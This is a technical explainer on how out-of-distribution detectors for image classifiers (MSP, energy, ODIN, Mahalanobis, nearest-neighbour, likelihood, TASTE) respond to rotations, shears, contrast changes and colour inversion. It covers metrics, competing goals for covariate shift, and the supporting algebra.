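# Out-of-distribution detection under geometric and photometric image shifts

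## What detectors score and what the transformations do to an image

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns one of those classes to any image it receives, so a classifier of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as an animal or a vehicle, sometimes with near-complete confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning aimed at identifying such images before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. An OOD detector gives each image an OOD score, which is meant to increase as the image looks less like the training data, and flags the image when the score passes a threshold.

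Besides new classes, a classifier can encounter familiar classes in images unlike those it was trained on. Cameras slip on their mounts, objects lie at an angle, fog flattens contrast, and some scanners produce negatives. These changes alter the pixels but not the class of the object, and they can be as small as one degree of tilt or as large as a half turn. How a detector responds depends on what its score measures and on what the transformation does to the pixels besides the intended change. Whether that response is good depends on what the detector is for, and researchers disagree about that.

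### Thresholds and metrics

A classifying network works in stages. Its layers turn the image x into a long list of numbers h(x), the features, which are the network's internal representation of the picture. The last layer forms one weighted sum of the features per class, and these sums are the logits f₁(x), …, f_N(x). The softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

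A detector can compute its score from any of these stages, or from a separate model of the pixels. In every formula below, a higher score means a less familiar image. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, uses the same convention, but many other papers flip the sign.

The threshold is usually set using ordinary images alone. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the common practice of choosing it so that a high share of ordinary images, typically 95%, passes. At that setting the detector flags 5% of unchanged images by design, and the effect of a rotation or a loss of contrast is measured as a change from that 5%.

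FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Lower values are better. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it this way, treating ordinary images as the positives, so an accepted unfamiliar image is a false positive. OpenOOD v1.5 treats unfamiliar images as the positives instead, so FPR95, taken literally, becomes the share of ordinary images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. The two values are equal when the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, and can differ otherwise.

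AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar or shifted image scores higher than a random ordinary one. A value of 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that the unfamiliar or shifted images tend to score below the ordinary ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) includes a note that AUROC stays the same if we swap which class counts as positive and also flip the sign of the score. AUROC compares random pairs of images, not each image with its own rotated copy, so a rotation could raise every image's score and still leave AUROC close to 0.5 if scores vary much more between images than the rotation changes them.

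### What each score reads

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the classifier's highest class probability with its sign reversed:

S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

The top softmax probability measures how far the leading class stands ahead of its rivals. Its absolute value is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar or correctly classified. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and obtained an average top probability of 91%, while the digits it misclassified averaged 86%. Ranking inputs by this probability was more useful, because noise still tended to score lower than real digits (AUROC 0.90).

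**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skip the normalisation and use the logits directly:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The energy E(x) measures the overall height of the logits and depends mostly on the largest one. It is related to MSP by log maxᵢ pᵢ(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x). Softmax confidence therefore cancels out the height of the top logit, so adding ten to every logit leaves MSP unchanged and lowers the energy by ten. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles) and compared its scores on a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from the SVHN dataset. The top probabilities were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

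Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score cut that classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The gain was not uniform, and AUROC fell slightly on the house numbers and by three points on a set of textures. MSP and the energy score remain standard baselines, but how detectors compare can depend on the metric. *TriScore* (2026) tested both scores with a CIFAR-10 classifier on images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 200 object classes. MSP and energy had almost the same AUROC (0.886 and 0.883), but their FPR95 was 47.2% and 62.4%, respectively.

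**ODIN.** The detector of Liang and colleagues keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and first nudges each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log maxᵢ pᵢ(x; T)), S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x̃; T)

At high temperature the exponentials become nearly linear, and the top probability is close to (1/N)(1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T). The score then depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. The nudge makes the score also depend on how much a small change to the image raises confidence, and Liang and colleagues observed that confidence rises more for ordinary images than for unfamiliar ones. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Tuning helped this result, because they chose T and ε for each test set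 using 1,000 images held out from the same set. Nobody has such images of a future camera fault. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for them by fixing T at 1,000 and choosing ε on ordinary images only.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved from the output to the features. They compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix C that all classes share, then measure the distance to the nearest class:

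S(x) = minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

The matrix C⁻¹ rescales the distance so that differences count for more in directions where training images vary little. The full method also adds a small ODIN-style change to the input and combines the distances from several layers. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of house-number images and the full version detected 96.4%, but the full version learns its layer weights from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution validation examples. A result labelled "Mahalanobis" can refer to either version.

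**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun and colleagues drop the assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. They scale every feature vector to length one, z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and take the distance to the k-th closest training image:

S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 50 on CIFAR-10, this score measures how sparse the training images are around the test image. In the same experiment, its average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 57.7% for MSP. The Mahalanobis results varied widely, from 9.2% on house numbers to 83.5% on photographs of places.

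The nearest-neighbour distance is computed on feature vectors scaled to length one, so it depends only on their direction. Energy also depends on their size. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call scores that depend on size magnitude-aware, and find that ordinary images produce larger feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. A transformation that shrinks the feature vectors without changing their direction would raise the energy and leave the nearest-neighbour distance unchanged.

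**Generative likelihood.** A different approach ignores the classifier. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, and the score is −log p(x), which reads how improbable the pixels are. One family of such models, the flows, passes the image through an invertible function g to a simple distribution q, usually a standard bell curve, and computes the density exactly:

log p(x) = log q(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

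The last term accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes space around x. A flow can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on, even though likelihood seems like the most direct measure of familiarity. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 2.39 bits per pixel value to images of house numbers and 3.46 to CIFAR-10's own test images, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. The difference is about 3,300 bits over each image's 3,072 values. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way.

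*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, offers an explanation. In many dimensions, samples can fall outside the region of highest density. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, yet practically every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away from it. The paper proposes testing whether an image's likelihood is typical of training images, and flagging values that are too high as well as too low. Altered images of known classes cause a similar problem. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), the raw likelihood of a flow built to detect such changes reached an average AUROC of only 0.258 on corrupted photographs. Reversing the score would have given 0.742.

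### What a transformation does to the pixels

Rotation, shear and translation are geometric transformations, which in principle move pixels without changing their values. Let u and v be a pixel's horizontal and vertical positions, measured from the centre of the image.

- Rotation by an angle θ: u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ
- Shear by a factor k: u′ = u + kv, v′ = v
- Translation by (s, t): u′ = u + s, v′ = v + t

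All three are affine maps, p′ = Ap + d, where A is a matrix and d is a displacement. To produce the new image, software applies the inverse map to each position p′ and looks up the original image's value at the resulting point, x′(p′) = x(A⁻¹(p′ − d)). This lookup and the fixed image frame cause three side effects.

Geometric transformations can blur an image through interpolation, because the source position usually falls between pixels and the software averages the neighbours. For example, linear interpolation turns black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, uniform grey when they are shifted sideways by half a pixel. Whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns of a square image need no interpolation, so they cause no blur. A sweep of rotation angles therefore mixes blurred images with sharp ones, and a rotation of 2° can remove more fine texture than one of 90°.

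Rotating a square image by an angle θ leaves the corners of its frame empty. The uncovered share of the frame is sin θ cos θ / ((1 + sin θ)(1 + cos θ)), or 4% at 5°, 7% at 10° and 17% at 45°. A horizontal shear by a modest k uncovers k/4 of the frame. Many programs fill the gaps with black, which adds hard-edged triangles that were absent from the training photographs. Others repeat the border pixels or mirror the image. Black fill is invisible on white digits against a black background, which is one reason why results on digits need not carry over to photographs.

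*Cropped content.* Content that moves out of the frame is lost. A rotation about the centre loses as much area as it leaves empty in the frame. A 4-pixel translation removes an eighth of an image 32 pixels wide but under 2% of one 224 pixels wide, so a shift given in pixels is hard to interpret without the resolution.

A detector that responds to a cat tilted by 10° may therefore be reacting to the black corners or the softened fur. Separating these explanations requires a control, such as a circular mask over both the upright and tilted images or a blurred but upright copy.

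Photometric changes leave positions fixed and alter values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a contrast change is

x′ = c + a(x − c)

where c is a pivot and a the contrast factor. A factor above 1 spreads the values away from the pivot, a factor between 0 and 1 draws them towards it, and a = 0 paints the whole image in the single shade c. The choice of pivot has consequences. If c is the image's own mean, average brightness stays put. If c is mid-grey, 0.5, then halving the contrast of a dark photograph with mean 0.2 also lifts its mean to 0.35, and a detector may be reacting to the added light.

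Colour inversion replaces x by 1 − x in every colour channel, turning white into black and red into cyan. It looks like an operation of its own, but it is a contrast change about mid-grey with a = −1:

0.5 + (−1)(x − 0.5) = 1 − x

Experimenters who want a gradual version often blend the image with its negative, using a weight b that runs from 0 to 1. The algebra gives

(1 − b)x + b(1 − x) = 0.5 + (1 − 2b)(x − 0.5)

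and this is again a contrast change, with a = 1 − 2b. At b = 0.25 the picture has half its contrast. At b = 0.5 it is uniform grey, whatever it showed before, and a detector with fixed settings must give every picture in the test set the same score. Past the midpoint the negative emerges and gains contrast until b = 1. The weight b is therefore a bad ruler for strangeness: a score that peaks in the middle and falls again may be behaving sensibly, since the middle is where the class has vanished from the image.

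Photometric changes don't cause interpolation blur or empty corners, but they can still destroy information. With a = 2 about mid-grey, values below 0.25 or above 0.75 leave the permitted range, and the software clips them to black or white. With a = 0.1, an image with 256 brightness levels keeps about 26 after rounding. Full inversion loses no information, because a second inversion restores the original exactly.

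### Three goals for a rotated cat

Researchers divide changes in the incoming images into semantic shift, where an image shows a class that was absent from training, and covariate shift, where the class is known but its appearance has changed. Covariate shift changes the distribution of images P(x) but keeps P(y | x), the relation between an image and its label y. For semantic shift, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) requires that the new labels have no overlap with the training labels. All the transformations above count as covariate shift as long as they preserve the label, which they don't always do. For example, a half turn makes a 6 into a 9, and the grey image at the midpoint of an inversion has no label.

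Researchers mostly agree that a detector should flag semantic shift. For covariate shift, they have set three incompatible goals, and "reliable under mild shift" means something different under each. Mild here means that the classifier's accuracy has fallen only a little.

One position is that a detector should flag every change. Hsu and colleagues introduce a single yes-or-no variable for whether an image came from the training distribution. They distinguish a new kind of animal from a cartoon of a known one, but the variable covers both, so a cat at an angle that never occurred in training is "out", just as a new animal would be. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) records the usual argument for this position, that covariate shift tends to cut accuracy substantially, so the system should reject the image. Flagging every change also helps with maintenance, because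 the accuracy a manufacturer measured on upright images may not hold for tilted ones, and an alarm can reveal a slipped camera before it causes mistakes. By this standard, a reliable detector's alarm rate climbs well above 5% while accuracy is still nearly intact, and its AUROC between shifted and ordinary images approaches 1.

**Another goal is to accept every known class.** Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that the point of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training images, so a detector that rejects a known object for its lighting or viewpoint works against the classifier it serves. In one of their benchmarks, a system learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one region's image bank and then receives X-rays from other sources. Rejecting those would make it useless outside its place of origin. A reliable detector under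 this goal does the opposite of one under the previous goal. Its alarm rate on mildly rotated cats should stay near 5% and its AUROC for separating them from ordinary images near 0.5, while it still separates new classes from both groups. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors do markedly worse on this combined test than on the standard one. Another drawback is that a detector must accept a cat even when it is rotated so far that the classifier calls it a frog.

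**Flagging the classifier's errors.** Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, start from the reason most papers give for building detectors, which is to prevent silent mistakes. They replace the "outlier" label with a failure label that equals 1 when the predicted class differs from the true one and 0 otherwise. They argue that under covariate shift there is no objective way to decide what counts as an outlier, such as the angle at which a tilted cat stops being ordinary, whereas whether the classifier was right is a matter of fact. A reliable detector then raises more alarms as errors increase, and raises them on the images the classifier gets wrong. The correct response to an image therefore depends on the particular classifier, and may change from "flag" to "accept" when that classifier is retrained.

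This third goal is the best choice when the alarm protects a decision, because it counts both unflagged mistakes and needless alarms as errors. For an engineer who wants to know that the camera has moved, the detector should flag every change. Accepting every known class suits a system that collects examples of new categories, since a rotated cat is not a new category.

Some detectors aim between these positions. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, separate methods that ask whether the images have changed from methods that look only at the classifier, and combine the two. For a classifier output f and a density p of the training images, they compute

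r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the pixels and Δ the sum of the second derivatives. Under mild conditions the average of r over the training distribution is zero. When the images shift, the average moves only to the extent that the shift points in directions to which f is sensitive, so a large change that does not matter to the classifier can leave it near zero.

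One photograph in *ImageNet-OOD* shows how the goals can conflict. A classifier identified an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and both MSP and energy scored the image as more familiar than 99% of a collection of images from unseen classes. After Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the bird, the prediction stayed correct and confidence fell to 98%. The image still scored as more familiar than 95.3% of the collection by MSP, but only 83.7% by energy and 61.4% by ReAct, a method that trims unusually large features. The drop is useful if the goal is to flag every change, but under either of the other goals, flagging this ostrich would be a false alarm.

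### How a small change in score becomes an alarm rate

Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of them. If a mild rotation raises the mean score by δ without changing the spread, the alarm rate becomes 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ) and AUROC becomes Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

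| Rise in mean score (standard deviations) | AUROC | Images raising an alarm | FPR95, if all shifted images should be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| 3.29 | 0.99 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies the alarms by two and a half, to 12.6 per 100 rotated images, although many readers would dismiss the resulting AUROC of 0.64 as barely better than chance. The detector is nearly useless to someone who wants every change flagged, because it misses 87 of every 100 rotated images. If the goal is to accept known classes, the rotation has added between seven and eight false alarms per 100 images, a serious burden if a person must look at each one. If the goal is to catch the classifier's mistakes, the detector's usefulness depends on how often the classifier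 is wrong. If rotation raised the error rate from 5% to 7%, at least 5.6 of the 12.6 alarms would be for correct answers, even if the detector caught every error.

When a shift raises detector scores by one standard deviation, AUROC reaches 0.76 and the detector flags 25.9% of the shifted images. Those images still belong to a known class, and the alarm rate is about five times what the threshold was set to allow. Catching 95% of shifted images requires a rise of 3.29 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. At an AUROC of 0.92, the detector still misses more than a third of them.

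Transformations can violate the assumption of equal spread. If a rotation doubled the standard deviation but left the mean unchanged, because some images scored as more unusual and others as more familiar, AUROC would stay at exactly 0.5 while the alarm rate rose from 5% to 20.5%. If the mean instead fell by half a standard deviation with the spread unchanged, the alarm rate would drop to 1.6%, below the 5% rate on unaltered images. The mean can fall this way when a transformation removes detail and a likelihood model assigns the smoother image a higher probability.

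## Why a score moves or stays still: theory

The table above takes a rise in the mean score as given. The size of that rise depends on what a transformation does inside the network, and in several cases algebra alone is enough to derive it.

### Invariant features and small angles

Let T be a transformation that leaves the features unchanged, so that h(Tx) = h(x) for every image x. Any score of the form S(x) = s(h(x)) then satisfies

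S(Tx) = s(h(Tx)) = s(h(x)) = S(x)

MSP, energy, the plain Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance all have this form, so T does not change their scores and no threshold can detect it. The predicted class does not change either. An unchanged score is a defect only if the detector is supposed to flag every change. Under the other two goals, the detector should make the same decision before and after T.

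Convolutional networks have approximately this kind of invariance to translation. They apply the same filters at every position, so moving an object across a plain background moves the filter responses with it, and a final average over all positions discards their location. The invariance is exact only if the object stays clear of the border and moves by a whole multiple of the network's downsampling step. Ordinary convolutional networks have no such mechanism for rotation.

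A transformation can also change the features without changing the logits. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions in which the features can move while every logit stays fixed. Such a movement cannot change the energy or MSP score, but it can change a feature-distance score. Some changes are obvious in the image but have a negligible effect on both features and outputs. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a few added black pixels.

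When the features do move, a Taylor expansion describes the response to a small rotation. Write S(θ) for the score of one image after rotation by θ:

S(θ) = S(0) + S′(0)θ + ½S″(0)θ² + …

If the object is equally likely to lean either way, the average score is

½[S(θ) + S(−θ)] = S(0) + ½S″(0)θ² + …

The linear term cancels, so the average response is approximately quadratic at small angles, and doubling a small angle quadruples the response. Suppose that a 10° rotation raises the mean score by half a standard deviation without changing the spread. If the quadratic term dominates, the mean rises by an eighth of a standard deviation at 5° and by two standard deviations at 20°. The alarm rates at 5°, 10° and 20° are then 6.4%, 12.6% and 63.9%. A detector that barely reacts at 5° may therefore raise alarms on most images at 20°.

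The linear term still affects individual images. If a cat scores as less familiar when it leans left, it scores as more familiar when it leans slightly right. This widens the spread of scores even where the mean hardly moves. If the camera slips, every image tilts the same way, so the effects of left and right tilts no longer cancel within each image, though they can still cancel across the dataset. Mirroring turns a left tilt into a right tilt, so the average response is the same in both directions if mirror images are equally common and receive equal scores.

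All of this assumes that the score varies smoothly with the angle, and ordinary image software can violate that assumption at exactly zero degrees. Suppose that linear interpolation moves a row of pixels by a small fraction t of a pixel, to the left or right with equal probability. The average new value at position p is

x(p) + ½|t| · [x(p+1) − 2x(p) + x(p−1)]

This is a slight blur whose strength grows with |t|, not t². The empty corners also grow in proportion to the angle, covering about θ/2 of a square frame for small θ in radians. A detector that reacts to blur or black corners can therefore produce a V-shaped curve around zero, whereas a smooth response to the rotation itself produces a rounded one. Testing closely spaced small angles helps to tell the two apart. Cubic interpolation removes the kink from blur, but not the one from the corners.

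### Contrast as a scaling of the logits

Fog and glare usually lower contrast, so the linear term does not cancel out. For one kind of network, the response to contrast has an exact formula.

Most image classifiers alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A layer usually also adds a learned constant, called a bias term, to each weighted sum. Suppose that the network has no bias terms and that its input is u = x − c, where c is the grey about which the contrast changes. A contrast factor a then turns u into au. For any a above 0,

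W(au) = aWu and ReLU(at) = a · ReLU(t)

where W is a layer's weight matrix. Each layer passes the factor a on to the next, as do average pooling, max pooling and the skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. At the end,

h(au) = a · h(u) and f(au) = a · f(u)

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) derive this rule in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*. They point out that multiplying the logits by a is equivalent to changing the softmax temperature, here to 1/a. This changes the confidence but not the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. For an image with logits (4, 1, 0), the scores are as follows.

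| Contrast factor a | Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (8, 2, 0) | 0.997 | −8.003 |
| 1 | (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | −4.066 |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.736 | −2.306 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.1, 0) | 0.415 | −1.280 |
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | −1.099 |

Halving the contrast makes the image look less familiar by both scores, and doubling it makes it look more familiar. If the classifier was right at full contrast, it is still right at a tenth of that contrast, so an alarm caused by the lower contrast is a false alarm when the goal is to catch errors.

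MSP moves in this direction unless all the logits are equal, because the top probability increases with a. Energy can move in either direction. With logits (1, −4, −4), the energy is −1.01 at full contrast, rises to −0.65 at half contrast and falls to −1.10 when the image is uniform grey, so the energy score would rate the grey image as slightly more familiar than the original.

A score that uses only the direction of the features cannot respond to this change, since

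h(au)/‖h(au)‖ = a · h(u)/(a · ‖h(u)‖) = h(u)/‖h(u)‖

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues is one example. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provides another. It separates each logit into the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Its score depends only on an angle, and is the largest cosine between the image's features and the mean features of any class.

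The plain Mahalanobis distance depends on feature length, so reducing an image's contrast can make it score as more familiar rather than less. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested SwinV2-B, an image transformer trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, and found that images with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether or not they belonged to a known class. Artificially shortening the feature vectors of unfamiliar images made detection worse. They also use feature length to explain the familiar scores often given to plain black or single-colour images, whose lack of variation tends to produce weak activations. Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one before computing the class means and covariance, which consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. In a bias-free ReLU network, this scaling would make the distance independent of contrast.

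The rule does not cover colour inversion, where a = −1, because ReLU(−t) is not −ReLU(t). A first-layer unit that is active for an image outputs zero for its negative, and later layers can turn that difference into almost any change in the score.

The rule describes most of a gradual inversion, provided the pixels are centred on mid-grey. Blending an image with its negative at weight b multiplies the centred pixels by a = 1 − 2b. The logits equal the original image's logits multiplied by a up to the midpoint, and the full negative's logits multiplied by |a| after it. A score that depends only on feature direction therefore stays constant for the first half of the sweep, jumps at the midpoint, where the features are all zero and have no direction, and then stays at the negative's value.

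### Bias terms and normalisation layers

Most real networks have bias terms, which weaken the rule in a predictable way. Write f_b for a ReLU network whose bias terms form the list b. Then

f_b(au) = a · f_{b/a}(u)

Lowering the contrast to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying every bias term by ten and then dividing the logits by ten. The predicted class and the direction of the features can both change. As the contrast approaches zero, the logits approach the network's output for uniform grey, which may strongly favour one class.

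Geng and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they multiplied pixel values by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. A standard ResNet-50 classified 75.4% of ImageNet images correctly at full scale, 66.7% at a quarter and 47.3% at a tenth. The version without bias terms stayed at 73.8% throughout. On CIFAR-100, a smaller ResNet with bias terms fell from 67.6% to 19.9% at a quarter scale. Contrast loss that doesn't affect the accuracy of a bias-free network can therefore greatly reduce that of an ordinary one, and a detector is then more likely to be justified in flagging the images.

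The grey level c about which contrast changes also matters. If preprocessing subtracts a different value m, the network receives a(x − m) + (1 − a)(c − m), whose second term is an unwanted uniform brightness shift. Activation functions other than ReLU cause smaller departures from exact scaling. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) observe in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, approaches the same scaling behaviour for large inputs but not for small ones.

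Normalisation layers can either break the rule or make the network ignore contrast altogether. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored from training. The stored mean does not shrink with the image's contrast, so it acts like a bias term. Layer normalisation computes both values from the current image's activations. Multiplying those activations by a factor also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by it, so the factor cancels. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) shows that rescaling a single input affects batch normalisation but not layer normalisation.

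If no bias term comes before the first layer normalisation, everything after that layer stays the same, including MSP and energy. *Instance Normalization* (2016), a method for transferring artistic styles between images, applies a similar correction to each image to discard its contrast. Neither method removes an inversion, which reverses the sign of the normalised values. The cancellation is also imperfect in practice because software adds a small constant to the denominator, and vision transformers add position information before their first normalisation layer.

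### Confidence far from the training data

In the worked example, doubling the contrast raised the confidence to 0.997, and tripling the contrast would raise it to 0.9999. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that confidence approaches 1 as an input is scaled up in almost every direction, even in networks with bias terms.

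A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the pattern of active units is fixed and the logits are an affine function, f(x) = Vx + d. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the path αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between two logits is

f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(V_k − V_j)x + (d_k − d_j)

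where V_k is the row of V for class k. If no two rows are identical, then for almost every x one class pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, and its probability approaches 1. The condition on the rows is mild. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output were constant. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only postpones the result, because a temperature of 1,000 just requires α to be 1,000 times larger.

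*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the argument to inputs that grow along a single coordinate. If V has no zero entries in the final region, every logit keeps changing as the coordinate grows, and the probabilities settle at fixed values. If the entries in that coordinate's column of V also differ from one another, one class reaches a probability of 1. When several networks are averaged and each meets the no-zero condition, four measures of uncertainty still converge to constants: MSP, the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance of the class probabilities, and the mutual information between the prediction and the network's parameters.

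The assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing coordinate, because moving along the boundary does not change the prediction. Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theory on a synthetic dataset with two input features, where about 6.3% of the plotted points violated the assumption. A single network and an ordinary ensemble both had large regions of constant certainty beyond the data. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

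These theorems explain why high confidence does not show that an input is familiar, but they are of limited use for mild image shifts. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits. Clipping at these limits stops contrast from rising indefinitely. Rotation does not fit the theorem either, because it rearranges pixel values and leaves their overall size roughly unchanged, so the image does not move outward along a ray.

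Layer normalisation can limit the growth of the logits. Ziomek and colleagues study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. Without layer normalisation, there is always some finite training set that makes the expected output grow without limit. Adding a single layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, however far it is from the training data. In their experiments on simple curves, ordinary two-layer networks kept extending the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

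The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, among all weights that fit the training data equally well, some can produce arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalisation. Predictions can still be overconfident when the logits are bounded. With ten classes, a top logit 10 above each of the others gives a top probability of 0.9996.

### TASTE and the direction of a shift

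TASTE, the method of Kozyra and Reinert introduced earlier, applies a Stein operator to the classifier output f. Such an operator turns a function into another whose average is zero under a chosen distribution, here the training density p:

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x) = (1/p(x)) ∇ · (p(x)∇f(x))

The second form shows why the average is zero. Multiplying it by p and integrating over all images gives the total outflow of the vector field p∇f, which is zero if the field decays away at large distances.

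Now let the test images follow a different density q. Integration by parts gives

E_q[r(X)] = −E_q[∇f(X) · ∇log(q(X)/p(X))]

where E_q is the average over q. The vector ∇f shows which changes to the input alter the classifier's output, and ∇log(q/p) shows the direction in which the distribution has moved. The average response is their overlap with the sign reversed. It is zero when the two are perpendicular everywhere, however large the shift, and it can also be zero if positive and negative overlaps cancel.

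For small shifts the response is linear. Kozyra and Reinert consider densities of the form q_ε(x) ∝ p(x)exp(εh(x)), where h determines which images become more common and ε sets the strength. Provided that h does not take extreme values too often and r has finite variance,

E_{q_ε}[r(X)] = ε · Cov_p(r(X), h(X)) + O(ε²)

Here Cov_p is the covariance over the training distribution. This agrees with the small-angle result. When left and right rotations are equally common, the density changes only at order θ², so a response that is linear in that change is quadratic in the angle.

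Kozyra and Reinert tested the idea on points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, with a small ReLU network trained to predict x₂ − x₁. They moved the distribution by 10 units in different directions. The log-likelihood of the points was almost the same for every direction, since it depends only on the distance moved. The TASTE response varied with direction and was strongest where the network's prediction error was largest.

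The result is easy to check with the exact function f(x) = x₂ − x₁. Its gradient is (−1, 1), its Laplacian is zero and ∇log p(x) = −x, so r(x) = x₁ − x₂. Moving the distribution 10 units along the diagonal (1, 1) leaves the average response at zero. Moving it 10 units along (1, −1) changes the average to 14.1, and moving it the same distance in the opposite direction changes it to −14.1. The exact function makes no errors, so the response measures how the shift affects the output, not whether the output is wrong. The trained network's errors coincided with the strongest response because the network extrapolated badly in the sensitive direction.

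The theory also describes average responses. In the exact example, moving the distribution by one unit in the sensitive direction changes the mean response by 1.41, which equals the standard deviation of a single point's response. One point is therefore weak evidence of the shift, but the average of 100 points would lie ten standard errors from zero.

For real images, the main difficulty is that nobody knows p. Kozyra and Reinert estimate ∇log p with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, and subtract the average response on training data. This correction guarantees a zero average when nothing has changed, even if the estimate is poor. Once the images do shift, an error remains, equal to

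E_p[(s̃(X) − ∇log p(X)) · ∇f(X) · (q(X)/p(X) − 1)]

where s̃ is the estimated gradient. The error depends on whether the mistakes in s̃ line up with the classifier's sensitivity and with the shift. When Kozyra and Reinert used a lower-resolution diffusion model on ImageNet, the average AUROC over five sets of unfamiliar images fell from 0.745 to 0.690. They acknowledge that there is no simple practical test of whether an estimate is accurate enough.

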